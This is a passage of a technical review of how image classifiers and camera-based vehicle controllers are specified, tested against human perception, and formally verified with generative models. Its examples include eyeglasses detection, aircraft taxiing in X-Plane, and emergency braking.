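*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents HyNeA, a method meant to limit such side effects. For each test, it trains a small extra network that steers a diffusion model. The training rewards pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer and penalises changes to the pixels. In the face experiments, the classifier detects 40 attributes, and the researchers targeted ten of them, including eyeglasses. A test succeeds when the targeted attribute's score changes sign. The researchers also count how many of the classifier's predictions for other attributes change at the same time.

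If the attribute is eyeglasses, the picture could meet this criterion because the glasses have disappeared. The study therefore has human raters judge whether the label still applies, rate the picture's realism from 0 to 1, and report whether they are unsure. Recording "unsure" as a result is better than discarding the pictures that people disagree about, since an ambiguous picture is a poor test whichever way the classifier answers.

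### A range that people can tolerate

Once a test image is valid, the tester has to decide whether a model should be expected to handle the change in it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. They turn this rule into requirements for models that recognise cars.

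They first needed a measure of how much a picture has changed. The setting of an image editor will not do, because the same increase in brightness makes a dark picture clearer and washes out a bright one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that estimates how good a changed picture looks to people compared with the original. A score of 1 means no loss, and a score above 1 means that the change improved the picture. The amount of visual change is then

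Δ = 1 − VIF,

or zero if the change is invisible or an improvement.

They chose eight changes using a checklist of hazards for computer vision: brightness, contrast, blur, frost, noise, JPEG compression and two colour changes. For each, they made 1,000 pairs of an original and a changed picture, covering the full range of Δ. About 2,000 people took part. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

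To find the limit, Hu and colleagues sorted the pictures by Δ and looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. For frost, this was at Δ = 0.84, and for blur at 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. People can evidently recognise a car in a very blurred picture. (For brightness, the table of limits gives 0.87 and the text 0.8.)

Within these limits, a model must be at least as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals, and its answers must stay the same as often as they do for pictures that have hardly changed. The second requirement has its own limit, set by how consistently people answered, and it can be tested without correct labels.

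The approach can't be applied directly to head angle. VIF suits changes such as blur and noise, which weaken the detail at each place in the picture or add interference to it. When a head turns, the detail moves, so VIF could show a large loss even though the glasses are as easy to see as before. For the eyeglasses specification, the tester would measure the change in degrees and ask people whether the person in the image is wearing glasses at each angle.

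### Why none of the 13 models passed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Most failures on ImageNet pictures were tiny. For example, ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise. The drops were larger on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, where one model lost 8 percentage points when the contrast changed.

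The test itself is part of the reason, because a model passes only if the tester can show with 95% confidence that its accuracy has not fallen at all. A model that is exactly as accurate on changed pictures as on originals will fail at least 19 times out of 20, since the estimated drop will be around zero and the margin of error will usually extend above zero. To pass reliably, a model would have to be more accurate on the changed pictures than on the originals.

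People were held to an easier standard than models. The range extends until people's accuracy has measurably fallen, so a drop too small for the experiment to detect counts as no drop. A model passes only if the test establishes that its accuracy did not drop at all. A fairer test would allow people and models the same small loss. By Hu and colleagues' figures, ResNet-50's accuracy under noise fell by less than 1.5 percentage points with 95% confidence, so it would pass if the tester allowed a loss of 2 points.

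The tests showed differences between models that ordinary benchmarks missed. One of the seven models ranked second for accuracy on compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, both on the benchmark and by Hu and colleagues' measure, but last for keeping its answers the same after compression.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, extended the method to 14 kinds of image corruption, each varied continuously from the untouched picture to one with nothing left to see. The team concluded that the robustness gap between people and networks is larger than previously known. They also found that some kinds of corruption affect people in similar ways, which could make human experiments cheaper.

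### People and models on unusual poses

Tests with changed viewpoints lead to a different conclusion about what people can do. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 objects upright and in random rotations on a plain background. Twenty-four people and a range of models chose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%. Some people saw the picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise. All of them later saw it for as long as they liked, and took two seconds on average.

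| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people recognised almost everything. The vision networks did about as badly on rotated objects as people who saw them for 40 milliseconds. Gemini 1.5 Flash already came close to human accuracy on this task in 2024, though newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

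The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and they took the wrong names from its mistakes. On the rest, people were still nearly perfect, while the best of the five networks scored 82%. The networks scored 91% to 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so neither the rendering nor the plain background explains the failures.

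People who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds were as accurate as the networks but failed on different pictures, while the networks tended to fail on the same ones as each other. All the networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks recognised the jellyfish from the pattern on its body. A limit based on how often people fail can therefore exclude pictures that a network classifies easily and include others that are very hard for it.

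Viewing time also affects which poses a specification covers. Suppose an auditor includes every pose that people recognise with at least 95% accuracy. With unlimited viewing time, these rotated objects qualify as a group, so failures on them count against the networks. But people score only 88.4% when viewing time is limited to 150 milliseconds, which puts the poses outside the range, and the same failures don't count.

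Hu and colleagues kept viewing times short to compare people fairly with networks, since a network also processes a picture in one quick pass. That makes sense for studying how the two see, but a requirement states what a system must do, so the viewing time used to set it should match the task. A driver may have a fraction of a second to notice a car, whereas someone checking a stored photograph for glasses can look for as long as necessary.

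### Objections to the human standard

One objection is that human performance is too low a standard for safety. People crash cars in fog. If the requirements stop where human eyesight begins to fail, they don't cover the thickest fog, where a car's vision system might be most useful. Hu and colleagues present their rule as a minimum, so a developer can add requirements beyond the human range or forbid the system from operating there.

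Their rule is also weaker than its name suggests. The human experiments set only the range of changes, and within that range the rule compares each model's accuracy with its own accuracy on unchanged pictures. In one of their worked examples, a model that classifies a third of the pictures correctly both before and after a change in brightness satisfies the accuracy requirement. A safety requirement would also need a minimum accuracy.

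Hu and colleagues discuss the opposite worry, that the human standard may be too hard for models to meet. They keep it to make the comparison fair, and suggest that training on images from the whole human range might let models meet it, though they did not test this. Gemini's score on rotated objects suggests that the standard is within reach, at least for poses.

Human performance can also be irrelevant to the task. People's ability to spot a car in a fifth of a second doesn't show how well they can judge its distance, and a crowd worker's view of an X-ray is weak evidence of how a radiologist would read it. Hu and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that their data apply only to one task, one kind of picture and one kind of change. Their limits for frost differ between ImageNet (0.84) and CIFAR-10 (0.61). Every new specification may therefore need its own experiment, with participants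 who can do the task.

A more basic difficulty is that a machine may use information that people cannot see. If a camera records faint differences in a very dark picture, a network might detect glasses where a person sees only black. Excluding that picture because people fail on it would hide the network's ability, or its weakness compared with networks that do detect the glasses. Whether the tester can use such a picture depends on how they made it. If they darkened a photograph of a woman wearing glasses, they know that she is still wearing them, and can test the classifier on pictures too dark for people. If a generator drew the dark face, someone has to see the glasses to confirm that they are there, so the test can only include pictures in which people can see them.

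For the eyeglasses specification, these objections matter little at 30 degrees, because people can still see the glasses easily. They would matter more at 80 degrees, where one lens is hidden and hair may cover the arm of the frame. An auditor who wanted to extend the range that far could photograph people known to be wearing glasses, and report the classifier's results separately for the pictures where human viewers miss the glasses.

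## Evidence from camera-based controllers for cars and aircraft

Unlike an eyeglasses classifier's answer, each steering command from a camera-based controller changes the next picture the controller receives. The controller's specification can therefore be *system-level*, meaning that it describes what the vehicle does over time, such as staying on the runway. The driving requirements that Mozumder and colleagues tested, such as not accelerating towards a close vehicle, are *single-image* specifications, because one picture and its output are enough to violate them.

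### One wrong image or many

Much of the research concerns an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. From each picture, a network estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line in metres and the angle θ between its heading and the runway in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ.

Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the line and points straight ahead. The correct steering angle is −1.48 degrees, but if the network estimates 3 metres, the rule gives −2.22 degrees. If the controller steers once a second, the aircraft will point 0.74 degrees too far left by the next picture. It then drifts about 6 extra centimetres per second until the controller corrects it using later pictures. The network's estimate would fail a single-image specification that allowed errors of up to half a metre, although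 the aircraft is in no danger on a runway 20 metres wide.

Repeated errors are more serious. If the network overestimates *p* by 2 metres in every picture, the aircraft settles 2 metres to the left of the line, where the estimate is zero. Errors often repeat because consecutive pictures are nearly alike, and a shadow that causes an error in one will usually still be there in the next. The network's average accuracy on separate pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

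### Computing where the aircraft can go

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proved system-level specifications for this task. They trained a GAN on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane. Its generator takes *p*, θ and two latent numbers, and produces a greyscale image 16 pixels wide and 8 high. The latent numbers account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

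Their first generator used convolutions, which most verifiers could not handle, so they trained a simpler network to copy it. The copy has four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 232,000 parameters. They joined it to the controller, as ApproxLine joins a generator to a classifier, so the verifier had four input numbers to deal with instead of 128 pixels. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Divide the positions from −11 to 11 metres and the headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
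2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller can produce for any state in the cell and any latent numbers.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could occupy next.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell. If no chain of cells leads from a starting cell to the edge of the runway, the aircraft provably stays on the runway from there.

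The proof succeeded for every sideways position on the runway, provided the aircraft pointed roughly along it. The proof was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards, probably because it had too little time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the line and 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

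The proof allows the latent numbers to take any value at every step, so it covers sequences in which centre-line dashes appear and vanish in ways no real taxi run would produce. This makes the specification harder to prove, but a successful proof is stronger.

### Images outside the generator's range

The proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator matches its training images. For each training image, they computed the closest image the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Their *recall* is the share of training images with a match within a chosen distance. In the worst match for the generator they used, the line at the edge of the runway had a slightly wrong angle. Another generator produced only images of the stretches between the centre-line dashes, and its recall was clearly lower.

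Recall helps in choosing a generator, but the proof still does not cover pictures the generator misses. Proofs that combine generated variation with pixel noise could cover some of those pictures, but Katz and colleagues leave such proofs to future work. They also measured recall on the generator's training pictures, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so recall on pictures from elsewhere could be much lower.

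They also narrowed the range of the latent numbers from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the possible codes. They did this because their first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed pictures near the original limits. They report that the change did not significantly reduce recall, which suggests that the narrower range excludes few realistic pictures. An auditor should still ask for recall before and after the change whenever somebody narrows a specification after seeing which parts of it cause trouble.

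### SEVIN's proofs about steering

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) present SEVIN, a method for proving single-image specifications. They recorded camera pictures and steering values (negative for left, positive for right) while a car drove itself around a track in the CARLA driving simulator. They then trained a variational autoencoder to compress each grey picture of 5,120 pixels into a latent code of eight numbers. Their autoencoder models the codes with a mixture of 16 bell curves, so that different kinds of picture can form separate clusters.

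Next, they group the codes by steering value. For each range of values, such as 0.1 to 0.4, they take codes within two standard deviations of the group's average and enclose them in the smallest convex region that contains them all. They can enlarge this region slightly to include small variations. Finally, they join the autoencoder's decoder D to the controller F and give the verifier α,β-CROWN this query:

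F(D(*z*)) is in A for every code *z* in C,

where C is the region of codes and A is the matching range of steering values.

Parameshwaran and Wang wrote five specifications. Two "safety" specifications prohibit steering right on left-turn codes or left on right-turn codes. Three "performance" specifications require the controller's output to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4. The verifier proved all five for two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, in less than a second each.

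To test brightness and motion blur, they altered the pictures, kept the steering values, and trained a new autoencoder on both the original and altered pictures. They then built new regions and repeated the proofs. The table shows how many of the five specifications the verifier proved at each level.

| Change | Level | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 80–120% of original | 4 | 5 |
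| Brightness | 60–140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness | 50–150% | not reported | 3 |
| Vertical motion blur | 1–2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Vertical motion blur | 3–4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Vertical motion blur | 5–6 pixels | not reported | 5 |

Of the 50 proofs attempted, 45 succeeded, and four of the five failures concerned steering values between 0.1 and 0.4. (The paper's discussion reports that ResNet18 also failed under the strongest blur, but the results table shows it passing.) Parameshwaran and Wang count a specification as unsatisfied whenever the verifier cannot prove it, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the controller made a mistake.

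The safety specifications are weak because a controller that always outputs zero satisfies both, even though it would drive off the road at the first bend. The performance specifications rule out that controller, but they would still accept one that outputs 0.1 in a bend that needs 0.4. Checking whether the car stays on the road requires including its motion in the analysis, which Parameshwaran and Wang plan to do later.

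It is also unclear which steering values define the regions. The text describes values that the simulator recorded, but the formula groups pictures by the controller's own output. If the formula is right, a successful proof shows only that the controller treats similar pictures consistently. AuditAI's eyeglasses formula has the same limitation.

They also report that verifying ranges of pixel values directly took almost ten times as long. But the two times are for different proofs, because a range of pixel values and a region of latent codes cover different sets of images.

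### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues looked for failures in TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing. They described the test conditions in Scenic, the kind of probabilistic programming language that Seshia and colleagues recommend. The VerifAI toolkit then chose conditions, ran each test in X-Plane for 30 seconds, and measured how far the aircraft was from breaking the specification.

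Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In many tests the aircraft started further away, so Fremont and colleagues gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there afterwards. They varied the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, the cloud type, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. TaxiNet met the specification in 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

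To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted the results against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. In clear weather, it did badly at 2 to 3 pm, even though the view was bright. They noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-weather tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon failures disappeared.

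They also replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and reran the failed tests. The aircraft met the specification every time, so all of the failures came from the network's errors rather than the steering rule. Testing on single images could have found those errors but would not have shown which ones take an aircraft off the runway.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network in three ways, each time with the same number of pictures as before.

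| Training pictures | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly over the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The last network rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line there. It did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway, which its higher overall score does not show.

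Some of the improvement was to be expected because the new training pictures came from the same ranges of conditions as the tests. The results don't show how the retrained networks would perform in other conditions, such as snow or darkness. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Proof and simulation on the same task

TaxiNet's failures don't contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues, who verified a different network under a different specification. Their proof also doesn't cover the conditions that caused most trouble for TaxiNet, because the generator was trained on data from one short stretch of runway, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work.

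The earlier study that introduced the verified controller had found sequences of pixel noise that steered the aircraft off the runway. This doesn't contradict the proof either, because the proof covers only images from the generator. In the verification study's simulations, the aircraft stayed on the runway from all nine starting positions and took similar paths with X-Plane's images and generated ones.

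*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) studies an emergency braking task in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. It divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and runs 5,000 simulations from each. At least one simulation ended in a collision for 3,463 of the cells. The verification method could prove that the car stops safely from only 2,669 others, which left 3,868 undecided.

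Many of these gaps come from rounding to whole cells. Suppose a car is 60 metres from an obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. In one 0.05-second step it moves at most 1.5 centimetres, but this can take it over the border into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The method then treats every position in that cell as possible. After 100 such steps, or 5 seconds, the computed positions reach the obstacle, although the car could have moved no more than 1.5 metres.

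Cai and colleagues reduce this error by joining several steps into one large network, so that they round less often. They could not prove any cell safe with one step at a time, but they proved 384 safe with two steps and 2,669 with three. On the taxiing task, their method reduced the final region near the centre line from 661 cells to 240. It also proved that the aircraft stayed on the runway with a coarser grid or a less thoroughly trained controller, which the older method could not do because its bounds were too loose.

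Slowing the braking controller from 20 decisions per second to 10 made it easier to verify but slightly worse at avoiding collisions. The undecided share of cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, because fewer steps meant less rounding, while simulations found collisions from slightly more cells.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since settled every cell of this task. They work both forwards from the starting state and backwards from a collision, and split difficult cells into smaller ones. The table shows their results for the same generator and controller. "Unsafe" means that a simulation found a collision starting from somewhere in the cell.

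| Study | Unsafe | Proved safe | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 3,464 | 6,536 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |

Of the 6,537 cells in which Cai and colleagues' simulations found no collision, Akinwande and colleagues proved all but one safe. They do not claim that the proof rules out rounding errors in the verification software. In most of the unsafe cells, no controller could prevent a collision. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, even at the strongest braking in the model. Such unavoidable collisions account for nearly a third of the grid.

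However, neither the proof nor the simulations cover much visual variation. The generator takes the distance and four latent numbers, and Cai and colleagues limit each latent number to between −0.01 and 0.01. They describe these numbers as following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If so, only about four in a billion random draws of the four numbers fall within the limits, and the generator produces almost the same image each time for a given distance. Simulations can cover so small a range thoroughly, so the close agreement may not extend to tasks in which light, weather and surroundings all vary.

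### Newer camera models

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables, so their model generates exactly one image for each state. On a braking task and three simpler control tasks, this made the bounds on how well the system meets its specification 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But because each state has only one image, the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting or weather.

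Geng and colleagues also penalise the camera model during training if the controller responds differently to a generated picture than to the original. In one task, this reduced the average gap between runs with original and generated pictures from 3.05% of the possible range of states to 0.07%. The penalty also makes the camera model depend on the controller under test, much as AuditAI's encoder depends on its classifier. They note that the model fits the controller rather than the camera if the penalty is too strong, so they give the penalty a small weight.

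For a colour version of the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues keep only one latent number, which represents the height of the sun. A proof covers every sun height from 0 to 90 degrees, a range that people can understand and dispute. It also allows the sun to jump between heights from one picture to the next. So far they have proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 are still unanalysed.

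Their model has 28,591 parameters and reproduces new simulator pictures better than the earlier colour generator, which has 3.86 million. The earlier generator may have learned from pictures that looked different, which would put it at a disadvantage. But the new model's typical error per pixel is still 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this proof, like the earlier proofs through generators, has a gap between generated and real pictures.

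The choice of controller also involves a compromise between accuracy and ease of verification. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original distance-estimating network with a smaller convolutional one because it was easier to verify. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and 10 with one of the original type and size. But the larger network's average error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the smaller one.

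None of these studies reports its method being used to certify a vehicle in service. All their camera images came from simulators, and Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. Akinwande and colleagues list training on real camera images among their next steps.
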